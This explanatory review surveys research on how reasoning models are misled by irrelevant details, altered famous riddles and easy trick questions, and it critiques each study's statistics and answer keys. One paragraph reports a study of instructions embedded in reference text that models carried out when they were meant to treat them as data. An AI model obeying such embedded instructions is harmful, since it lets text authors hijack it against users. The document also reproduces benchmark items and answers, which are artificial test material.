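| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

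Every kind of distractor lowered the average of every model, and the hard negatives did the most damage. Lee and colleagues summarise this as a drop of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models, which is misleading. The 80% belongs to the small model in the last row, whose average went from 32.4 to 6.3. It also depends on how they calculate the average. They use the harmonic mean of the 11 scores,

H = 11 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₁)

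and a single score near zero pulls H down almost to zero. For this model, one of the tool-use scores fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, the same 11 scores go from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the drop is 38% with the harmonic mean and 29% with the ordinary one. These are still large losses.

The losses also vary widely. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 70.2 to 35.2 on a set of varied reasoning tasks, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, where the distractors were noticeably shorter. DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from 76.0 to 41.4 on the same competition. Most of these questions are far from trivial for people, and most of the distractors outside the AIME are longer than 12,000 tokens, the length of a long magazine article. The study is therefore good evidence that irrelevant text harms reasoning models in general,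 but only indirect evidence about easy questions.

Similarity to the question helps explain which details are harmful. Lee and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each distractor was to its question and sorted the pairs into five groups. In the groups with more similar distractors, the models thought for longer and got fewer answers right. Longer distractors did not make them write more, so the amount of text does not explain the longer thinking. They infer that models use the extra tokens to check whether the similar material matters, which is consistent with the trace in which Claude Opus 4 puzzled over the 13%.

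They then measured attention in a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, as it answered the mathematical two-object questions of Gema and colleagues. Attention determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. Strong attention to the distractors was more common in the attempts the model got wrong than in those it got right. This confirms that the distractors were involved in the errors, but it doesn't show what started the errors, because a model that writes at length about a distractor, such as a percentage, has to attend to it whatever made it begin.

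Reinforcement learning could in principle teach a model to ignore irrelevant details. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on questions with distractors and rewarded it only for right answers, which raised its average score with hard negatives from 24.6 to 31.5. When they added a reward for picking out the useful information, the score reached 33.4. In other tests, the share of distracted traces fell as training with the added reward went on. Rewarding only the final answer discourages distraction less directly, because a model gets the same reward whether it ignored the distractors or reached the right answer by luck.

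Thinking can also protect against distractors. *DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant information to school mathematics problems in Bangla. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small non-reasoning model prompted to work step by step, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. Reasoning models did substantially better, and one of them, Qwen3-8B, had the highest score of all the models tested, at 71.4%. In *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), the distractors were instructions inside a reference text, which the model was supposed to treat as part of the text and not carry out. Thinking made the Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters worse at this, but it helped larger models with a mixture-of-experts design, which use only part of their network for each token. Whether thinking makes a model more easily distracted therefore depends on the model and the kind of distractor.

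### Are the details really irrelevant?

Researchers were adding irrelevant details to mathematics problems before o1 existed. Mirzadeh and colleagues, mostly at Apple, published the best-known test of this kind a month after o1 appeared. In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini, a small reasoning model, subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

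Adding one irrelevant clause lowered the accuracy of every model the researchers tested, by as much as 65%, and o1-preview also declined significantly. Prompts that included eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause didn't help. The researchers concluded that models imitate the steps in their training data and do not really reason.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) suggests a less damning explanation, that many of the clauses may be relevant after all. Apple had not released its questions, so the project had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones, of which 945 were usable. On these, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed much the same kind of drop as the models of 2024. But in many of the questions the clause could reasonably change the answer. In one, a review finds that three of a basketball player's three-point baskets were worth only two points. GPT-5.5 judged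 the clause irrelevant in just 117 of the 945 questions. On those, the models lost between zero and two percentage points, which is no more than chance would produce.

This is a serious objection to the size of the original effect, but the judge was itself a language model. If models tend to mistake a certain kind of irrelevant detail for a relevant one, GPT-5.5 may have thrown out the questions that would have exposed the mistake. Claude Opus, as a second judge, kept about 36% of the questions, three times as many as GPT-5.5, and the drop was still too small to distinguish from chance. But the two judges often disagreed about individual questions, and no person determined which was right. The objection also doesn't excuse o1-mini's error on the kiwi question, because the smaller kiwis should still be counted.

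The two-object questions are open to a similar objection. If a friend thinks it unlikely that you have more than 38 games, that suggests you might have quite a few, so "at least 2" was not a foolish thing for Claude Opus 4 to write. A careful reader might even reply that the prompt doesn't settle the total. But nothing in the prompt supports 26. Ambiguity can explain why the model didn't immediately give the simple answer, but not why it produced 13 × 2 instead.

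No one appears to have published a rerun of the two-object test on any model released since late 2025, so it is unknown whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would still reason its way to the wrong count of an apple and an orange. The closest repetition on recent models is *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, which used ordinary word problems and did not vary how long the models thought.

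## What happens when a familiar riddle is slightly altered?

An altered riddle is a well-known puzzle with a small change that makes the remembered answer wrong and the right answer obvious. Like an easy question with distractors added, it can look hard, but in this case because it resembles a particular hard question the model saw in training. The imitation paradoxes of Gema and colleagues worked in much the same way. Studies of altered riddles mostly start from puzzles that circulate widely on the internet, so models have been trained on the solutions as well as the questions.

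### Fifteen purple chameleons

In the chameleon puzzle that Malek and colleagues altered, both animals in a meeting turn the third colour, so each meeting lowers two of the three counts by one and raises the other by two. You can solve the original puzzle by looking at the remainders when the counts are divided by 3. Adding two changes a remainder in the same way as subtracting one, so each meeting lowers all three remainders by one (with 0 going to 2). The original counts of 13, 15 and 17 have the remainders 1, 0 and 2, which are all different and stay different because they change together. If all 45 chameleons had the same colour, the counts would be 45, 0 and 0, and the remainders would all be equal, so the chameleons can never all become the same colour.

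The altered version needs no remainders, because the 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons can meet in pairs and all turn maroon.

o1 gave the right answer to this version, "yes", but it used the method of the original. It defined

S = (P + 2Y) mod 3

where P and Y are the numbers of purple and yellow chameleons and "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3. No meeting changes S. It starts at 0, because 15 + 30 = 45, and it would be 2 if all the chameleons were purple, 1 if they were all yellow and 0 if they were all maroon. o1 concluded that they can all turn maroon, since only that outcome matches the starting value.

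This doesn't follow, because a quantity that never changes can rule out an outcome but can't prove that one is possible. Three purple chameleons alone on an island have S = 0, and so do three maroon ones, but the purple ones will never turn maroon because they have no chameleons of another colour to meet. o1's answer didn't mention that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a non-reasoning model, also used remainders, but it made mistakes with them and answered "no", as if it had been asked the original question.

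### Ninety-seven puzzles and their trivial versions

In another of Malek and colleagues' 97 pairs, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes the state of every third one, and so on. Ten lockers are open at the end. In the altered version, only the first two people walk past, which leaves 50 open. A Gemini model answered 10 to both versions.

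Four people marked the models' answers by hand. These are the percentages of correct answers, with the gaps calculated from them:

| Model | Original | Altered | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking off) | 77.3 | 48.5 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 40.3 |
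| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | 61.9 |

The paper's text gives gaps of 9.1 points for o3 and 54 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but neither figure matches the paper's table.

Every model did worse on the altered puzzles than on the originals, even though the altered ones are easy. The four reasoning models (top four rows) did better on the altered puzzles than the others, but even o3 got a quarter of them wrong. These scores don't measure how often a random small change would fool a model, because the puzzle writers had instructions to try each altered puzzle on large models and start again if the models got it right. This selection lowers the scores, and it may also make newer models look better by comparison if the models used for the check were older.

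The researchers also looked for material in the answers that belonged to the original puzzle. They found it in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 answers and 38 of o1's. In 22 cases, o1 gave a wrong answer that was almost exactly the solution to the original. Of its 39 wrong answers, 32 contained at least some recalled material. (The researchers left out o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which often gave only a final answer.)

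One of o1's 22 concerned the "Linda problem", a famous question about probability. The original describes Linda as a bright, outspoken woman with a history of activism and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first is more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The altered version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. o1 named the problem, explained the classic reasoning correctly and answered that she is more likely to be a bank teller.

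In another altered riddle, there are two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left. o1 gave the original riddle's answer, three ducks, and explained that "Chicken" must be the nickname of one of them.

### Do models remember the puzzle or fail to understand it?

A model might fail an altered puzzle because it can't do the reasoning, even when the reasoning is easy, or because its memory of the original misleads it. To find out which, Malek and colleagues took 64 of the altered puzzles with simple answers and had models rewrite them in a new setting with the same logic. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different clubs meet, both switch to the third. The new setting should help a model that was misled by memory, but not one that can't do the reasoning.

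| Model | Original | Altered | Altered and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking off) | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 |

All nine models did better on the reworded versions, by 5 to 19 points. For o3, the difference is about three questions, which could be chance in a single model, but chance is less likely to explain an improvement in all nine.

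Selection probably accounts for some of the improvement. The researchers kept an altered puzzle if models failed it, but they kept a reworded one only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. A puzzle that one model can solve is likely to be easier for the others too. The improvement doesn't come only from models solving their own questions, because GPT-4o wrote none of the reworded puzzles and still gained the most.

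The scores in this table are not comparable with those for the full set. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only six of the 97 originals in the full set but about 18 of the 64 in this table, which is impossible if both tables use the same answers and marking. Comparisons within this table are safer.

Recall also doesn't fully explain the failures. o1 got about 41% of the reworded puzzles wrong, although their wording no longer resembled the famous versions. Some may still have been similar in substance. The puzzle about football fans who convert in pairs, for example, is the chameleon puzzle in a new setting, and a strong model could recognise it. Other puzzles may be harder than the researchers thought.

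Reasoning models generally have an advantage, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 36% on the altered puzzles, while plain Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 53%. The two were almost level on the originals. Thinking may have given the model more opportunity to recite the old solution, but something else must also have contributed, because the gap was even wider on the reworded puzzles (48% against 70%), where memory of the wording should matter less.

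### Why the remembered answer is hard to resist

A language model first learns to predict the next token in existing text, and only later learns to reason. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether o1-preview still showed the effects of that first stage. One task was to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The steps are the same whatever the message, but o1-preview decoded 92% of the messages correctly when the answer was highly probable text and only 47% when it was highly improbable. It also tended to use more thinking tokens on the improbable ones.

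Earlier models had a related weakness, doing much worse on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. This weakness had largely disappeared in o1. On the acronym task, o1-preview scored 99.9% on the rare version and 100% on the common one. The difference reappeared only in harder tests, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

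None of these tasks is a riddle, but they offer indirect evidence that suggests how altered riddles cause trouble. When almost every word of a question matches a famous text, the famous solution is a very probable continuation, and a single changed number has to outweigh all the matching words. A reasoning trace gives the model a chance to notice the change. But the model also writes the trace by predicting tokens, and if the opening lines follow the old solution, they become part of the input for the next ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the preference for probable text might enter as o1 writes its reasoning, or as it chooses between several lines of reasoning. They could not check because OpenAI hides the traces.

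Models can also be drawn to the usual answer outside puzzles. *MedEinst* (2026) uses medical cases altered so that the typical diagnosis is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell for 60.9% of these traps, though the cases require specialist knowledge and are far from trivial.

### How do people do on the same riddles?

Malek and colleagues did not test people on altered puzzles. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested both people and models in *The Riddle Riddle*. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which is simply the next day.

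Nine models each answered all 60 riddles ten times. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the responses, and its marks agreed closely with those of a person who checked 240 responses. The researchers recruited 100 adults at Princeton University, who each answered three original and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit.

| | Original riddles (% correct) | Altered riddles (% correct) |
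|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |

People did much better on the altered riddles than on the originals, while the models did much worse. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception and did slightly better than people on these riddles.

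These scores count any answer that makes logical sense. For example, a model got credit for replying that the horse was called Sunday and left on a Monday. Under the stricter marking the researchers originally planned, which allowed one answer per riddle, people scored 36.7% and 77.4%. Even the lenient answer key is debatable in places. One altered riddle asks when the end of Christmas is, and only December 25 counts as right, although in some traditions the Christmas season runs into January. This may partly explain why people also missed about one altered riddle in five.

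The comparison on the original riddles favours the models, because the researchers discarded a person's answer if that person already knew the riddle but kept every answer from the models, which had almost certainly read many of them. To measure how well the models knew the originals, the researchers gave each one the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. All nine models could complete the echo riddle, which begins "I speak without a mouth", but there were others that no model could complete.

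Fascendini and colleagues then compared this recall with accuracy. When a model's recall of an original riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that original were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. A model with a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle would therefore have about a 43% chance if its recall of the original were one standard deviation better. This is the most direct evidence that recall causes some of the errors. It's only a correlation, but if the models that remembered more were better or worse in general, their scores should have moved in the same direction on both versions.

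A model that remembers a riddle can still solve an altered version of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86% of the altered ones, compared with Claude's 35%.

The study provides little evidence about reasoning models in normal use. The researchers report that thinking was off for every response from all nine models, and the prompt asked for only one sentence of explanation, which left little room to reason in the visible answer either. The researchers' conclusion that current models lack flexible reasoning is therefore too broad. They showed that models answering immediately often respond to anything that looks like a riddle as if it contained a trick.

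### Results with thinking on

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, tested some models that do think first. They altered 25 well-known puzzles by hand to produce 149 variants with different answers. If a model found a valid answer that they had not intended, they changed the wording to rule it out. Three people marked the answers of the six commercial models:

| Company | Model labelled "thinking" | Model labelled "non-thinking" |
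|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3: 59.7% | GPT-4o: 29.5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 58.4% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 48.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 54.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 46.3% |

The model labelled "thinking" scored higher in every row, but each row compares two different models, so thinking may not be the reason. The better model in each pair also missed some puzzles that the other solved. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed and missed only three that GPT-4o solved. The newer Claude model solved 37 that the older one missed, but missed 25 that the older one solved.

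The paper describes accuracy on the unaltered puzzles as near-perfect and claims that people outperform models on the variants, but it gives no scores to support either statement. Some variants are also not trivial. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot day in heavy rain, without a bridge and without getting its fur wet. The heat rules out the classic answer, that the river is frozen, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. The variant still depends on a trick, and many people would miss it.

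A fair test of thinking compares the same model's answers with thinking on and off. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, using 80 altered puzzles based on ten classic ones. One starts with a pair of rabbits, as in the medieval puzzle whose solution is the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), but this pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, concluded that the infertility must be temporary, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

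Across 16 attempts at each puzzle, switching thinking on lowered accuracy from 67.7% to 37.2% for Qwen3-32B, from 64.5% to 38.0% for Qwen3-235B, and from 73.3% to 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash (65.9% and 65.6%). The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both settings, so even with thinking off, the models could reason in their visible answers.

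The models had usually taken in the altered condition. According to a language model that read the start of each trace, Qwen3-32B grasped it in 96% of attempts, far more often than it reached the right answer. To see where the reasoning went afterwards, Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of a trace with two written solutions, one to the original problem and one to the altered problem. They calculated

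C = (1/p) × Σ 1[sim(r_i, original solution) > sim(r_i, altered solution)]

where p is the number of paragraphs, r_i is the ith paragraph and sim measures similarity in meaning. The bracket counts as 1 if the comparison holds and 0 otherwise, so C is the share of paragraphs that are closer to the old solution. Up to about 40%, this share had little effect on accuracy. Above that, accuracy fell sharply. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the share tended to grow as the reasoning went on.

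This is consistent with the model understanding the question and then switching to a familiar solution. It doesn't prove that the familiar solution caused the error, since a trace that ends with the old answer will naturally resemble the old solution. The puzzles are also a limited test, because all 80 come from ten originals and some answers are debatable. In one puzzle, you know where a secret scroll is and have to find it with as few inspections as possible. The official answer is one, but a model that thinks longer might reasonably argue for none.

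These results seem to contradict the two studies in which reasoning models did better on altered puzzles, probably because the comparisons were different. o3 differs from GPT-4o in much more than thinking, whereas Jang and colleagues changed only the setting in the four comparisons above. The gap between Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version, which are closely related models, is also in the same direction as their results. For the models of early 2025, then, there is good evidence that o3 handled altered riddles better than GPT-4o, but only weak evidence that thinking was the reason.

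### Might the model take the change for a misprint?

If you receive a famous riddle with one word changed, you may well assume the sender made a mistake. If nine out of ten people who sent such a riddle to a chatbot had misremembered it, a model that answered the original would give most of them what they wanted. An experimenter who had changed the word on purpose would mark that answer wrong every time.

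Some altered riddles invite this reading. *PHANTOM RECALL* includes a puzzle about three ants on the corners of a triangle. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. The ants avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in two of the eight possible cases, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide. But a random pick requires more than one option, so the phrase looks like a mistake. One model wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", then answered 3/4. This is a reasonable reply to a badly worded question, and a user who meant the words literally could easily see that the model had read them differently.

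Jang and colleagues found that reasoning models often respond as if the question might contain a typing error, a bad translation or some other fault, so the objection is right about how some of the errors arise. In a test on altered competition mathematics problems, not puzzles, the researchers told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typographical errors and that it had to follow the instructions as written. Accuracy rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, depending on the wording, compared with 72.8% on the unaltered competition problems.

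If suspected misprints were the main cause, the reassurance should have helped more. But the test used only 34 altered questions, and the margins of error are about as large as the gains. Some of the questions are also faulty. One published example asks for the least possible value of a sum in which one term can be any number greater than 1, so there is no least value. In another, from a companion set, the answer key accepts x = −1, which makes the question divide by zero, so a model that gave only the correct solution, x = 3, would not match the key. Reassurance can't fix a wrong answer key, so misprints may explain more of the gap than the test indicates.

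Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried something similar on puzzles. They told the models not to use memorised solutions or "standard" interpretations that the question didn't state. The five open models gained between 4.7 and 10.1 points and the commercial ones about 10, which again left many errors. The researchers also told the models to read the question twice and check the answer, so the gains may have come from that.

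A model should do better when the famous wording is gone whether it suspects a misprint or recites from memory, so we can't use the reworded puzzles to tell which it is doing. The human scores don't help much either, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who knew the riddle. The remaining participants couldn't have taken the altered version for a misprint of a riddle they didn't know.

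The size of a change helps show whether a model could reasonably mistake it for a typing error. A typo could plausibly turn 13 chameleons into 15, but it couldn't add a whole sentence about Linda's activism to the Linda problem. Jang and colleagues stated in one puzzle that it was "not a Tower of Hanoi problem", referring to the famous puzzle with discs and pegs, but a model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In other cases, the model uses the new wording but distorts the facts to fit the old answer. The old riddle about three deadly rooms includes lions that haven't eaten for three years, so they must be dead. When *PHANTOM RECALL* changed this to three days, one model repeated the new number and wrote that lions can't survive that long without food or water. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, made the same kind of error on a river crossing in which the boat now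 holds 300 kg. It correctly added up the passengers and supplies to 290 kg, noted that this was within the limit, and then wrote that they couldn't all cross at once because the boat could carry only 300 kg.

Even when a question probably contains a misprint, a model can tell the user which question it is answering, as the model did in the ants problem. o1 mentioned the "classic form" of the Linda problem but never told the user that their question was different.

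## Do models also fail easy questions that have no famous original?

Altered riddles can't show how widespread the weakness is. Models may fail only when they remember the answer to a similar question, which would make the problem narrow, because few everyday questions resemble a famous puzzle. If they also fail new easy questions, the problem is broader and users will find failures harder to predict.

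### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) builds a test around a short problem called "Alice in Wonderland". Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. If she has three brothers and six sisters, each brother has seven sisters. Sibling puzzles are common, but this one's answer changes with M, so a model has no single famous answer to recite. The researchers judge that adults, and arguably children, can solve it easily.

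They made four versions with different values of N and M, none above seven, and put each version to each model at least 30 times. The wording and the steps to the solution stay the same, so a model that understands the problem should do about equally well on all four. GPT-4, with 60 attempts per version, was almost never right on one version and almost always right on another. Chance can't explain this. If the true success rate is p, the standard error of a score from n attempts is

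√(p(1 − p) / n)

which is at most 6.5 percentage points when n is 60.

Across the four versions, GPT-4o averaged 58.9% correct, Claude 3 Opus 50.7% and GPT-4 48.0%. Most of the other non-reasoning models scored well below 40%, and some never gave a correct answer.

To check whether the models could handle family relations and simple sums, the researchers kept the opening sentence and changed the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M), and how many girls there are in total (M + 1). Models that almost always failed the original did well on these, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. The models could therefore add the numbers and count Alice among the girls. The original also requires looking at the family from the brother's position. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models don't reliably recognise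 the same structure when the numbers change, which is consistent with the differences between versions of the original. But each of the new questions is also easier than the original, so the models may partly be struggling to combine steps they can do separately.

The researchers published the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, solved nearly every version, even with Bob in place of Alice, but its accuracy dropped sharply on a then-unpublished variant that involved both Alice and Bob. The researchers suspect that Claude's training data included the published problem. In a separate experiment, they trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on generated examples of the original problem. Its accuracy on most versions rose from near zero to near 100%, but it still did poorly on the variant with both children. This shows that a model can learn to solve one problem without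 learning to solve a closely related one, though it doesn't prove that this happened with Claude.

### Did reasoning models do better on Alice's problem?

For reasoning models, Nezhurina and colleagues dropped the original and used variants that were less likely to be in the training data. In "AIW Friends", male and female friends take the place of brothers and sisters, and an extra sentence rules out other readings. The answer still has the form M + 1. Here are the scores beside those on the 2024 AIME, in percent:

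| Model | 2024 AIME | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 58.8 |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 53.7 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 52.9 |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-8B | 41.7 | 15.0 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 10.7 |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0 | 7.0 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 0.3 |

A high score in competition mathematics is a poor predictor of how a model will do on a problem about friends. OpenThoughts3-7B beat o1-mini on the AIME but solved only 7% of the easier problems. The 0.3% in the last row is lower than the score of a much smaller model that DeepSeek trained in the same way. The model that scored 0.3% solves most AIME problems, so its near-zero rate looks more like one mistake repeated every time than generally weak reasoning.

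Reasoning training nevertheless helped a great deal. The researchers averaged the scores on AIW Friends and two harder variants, one with cousins, uncles and aunts and one with circles of colleagues. Even the largest non-reasoning models scored well below 20%. Most reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters scored between 30% and 60%, and o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70%. DeepSeek-R1 also clearly beat DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model. This comparison is fairer than most because DeepSeek made R1 from V3.

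Scores still swung between equivalent versions of the same problem. DeepSeek-R1 did much better on some sets of numbers than on others, as did QwQ-32B and several models trained to imitate reasoning traces. o1-preview and o3-mini varied only a little, although the paper's introduction lists o3-mini among the models with strong fluctuations. Nezhurina and colleagues point out that OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the two models may have seen similar problems before. That is possible, but the same could be said of any closed model that does well on a public test.

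The models in these results date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that their problems are not very diverse. In late 2026, models still show some sensitivity to differences between equivalent questions. The top five models in Kelly and colleagues' results got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but they got every question in a group of near-identical questions right only 85.8% of the time.

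### Walk or drive to the car wash?

In early 2026, people began sharing another question that models got wrong. You want to wash your car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should you walk or drive? You have to drive, because the car has to be there.

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports a test by the AI company Opper. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On the first attempt, 42 of the 53 chose to walk. Opper then asked every model ten more times:

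| Correct out of 10 | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite) |
| 8 | GLM-5, Grok-4.1 Reasoning |
| 7 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 models, including Kimi K2.5 (5), Gemini 2.5 Pro (4) and DeepSeek v3.2 (1) |
| 0 | 33 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |

Nearly all the wrong answers recommended walking because 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel, which is good advice for almost any other errand. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that distance influenced six models' answers between 8.7 and 38 times as much as the goal of the trip. The effect of distance followed an S-shaped curve that stayed roughly the same whatever the context, so the models were largely judging distance and ignoring why the person was going.

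These errors have a similar cause to those on altered riddles. In both cases, something the model has learned too well overrides the facts of the question. Here it is a general rule that is usually right, so even a question nobody has written before can trigger the error.

Some models came close to the right answer before rejecting it, much as Claude Opus 4 did with its two games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash anyway, then chose to walk. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on the first attempt, but only on the grounds that producing food for the walker pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the ten repeats it gave the same reason but chose "walk" every time. Because the question has only two options, a model can be marked correct even if its reasoning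 ignores the need to have the car there.

The test gives mixed evidence on whether thinking helps. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times and the non-reasoning version never. Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, and Kimi K2 Instruct was never right. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, older model, was right every time, while the far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. Opper used each company's default settings, which leave thinking off in some models, so GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were never right, may not have reasoned before answering.

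Opper also had the polling company Rapidata give 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% said "drive", far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. Some of the others probably tapped a button without reading carefully, but the result shows that not everybody gets even this question right. Wunderlich compares the figure to GPT-5's seven out of ten, but GPT-5 gave different answers to an identical question, whereas each person answered only once. Most people who see why the car must be there would presumably choose "drive" every time. The 33 models that never chose "drive" did clearly worse than people.

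### A hundred questions with traps

The car-wash question is a single item, so it can't show how common such errors are. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 questions in 20 categories, each built around a different trap. One question is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency just across the street. The phrase "across the street" suggests walking, since most people would walk that distance, but walking would leave the car behind.

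Questions of this kind were one of the two hardest categories, and the eight models averaged 40% correct on them. GPT-4o got none of them right. Claude Opus 4.6, which never missed the car-wash question in Opper's ten repeats, scored 73%.

The next table gives each model's accuracy over all 100 questions and its consistency, the share of questions it answered correctly every time.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) |
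|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 80.3 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7 | 69.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o | 39.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7 | 24.0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly as accurate as the larger Claude models but much less consistent, so a user who asked it the same question again would more often get a different verdict.

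Thinking raised accuracy by 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.3 points for GPT-5.4. The paper says each model answered each question ten times, but its totals add up to 300 answers per model, or three per question. The gains are therefore only nine and ten extra correct answers, which could easily be due to chance.

Tang also reports an "overthinking paradox", in which thinking helps with some traps and hurts with others. With thinking, GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20 on questions that depend on the exact scope of a word. Each category has only five questions with three answers each, so GPT-5.4 lost four answers out of 15 and Claude lost three. A single question that went from always right to always wrong would account for Claude's loss. The largest gain, 33.3 points for Claude on questions about what a speaker really wants, is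 five answers and calls for the same caution.

Tang then had all eight models answer the questions in Chinese. The average fell only slightly, from 66.6% to 64.0%, but some models' scores changed more. Claude Opus 4.6 without thinking rose from 77.3% to 83.3%, and GPT-5.4 with thinking fell from 74.0% to 65.7%. In Chinese, both models therefore did worse with thinking than without it, by 3.3 points for Claude and 5.0 for GPT-5.4. BrainBench thus provides no good evidence that thinking helps or hurts on such questions. The difference between generations is much larger. GPT-5.4 scored 31 points higher than GPT-4o even with thinking off.

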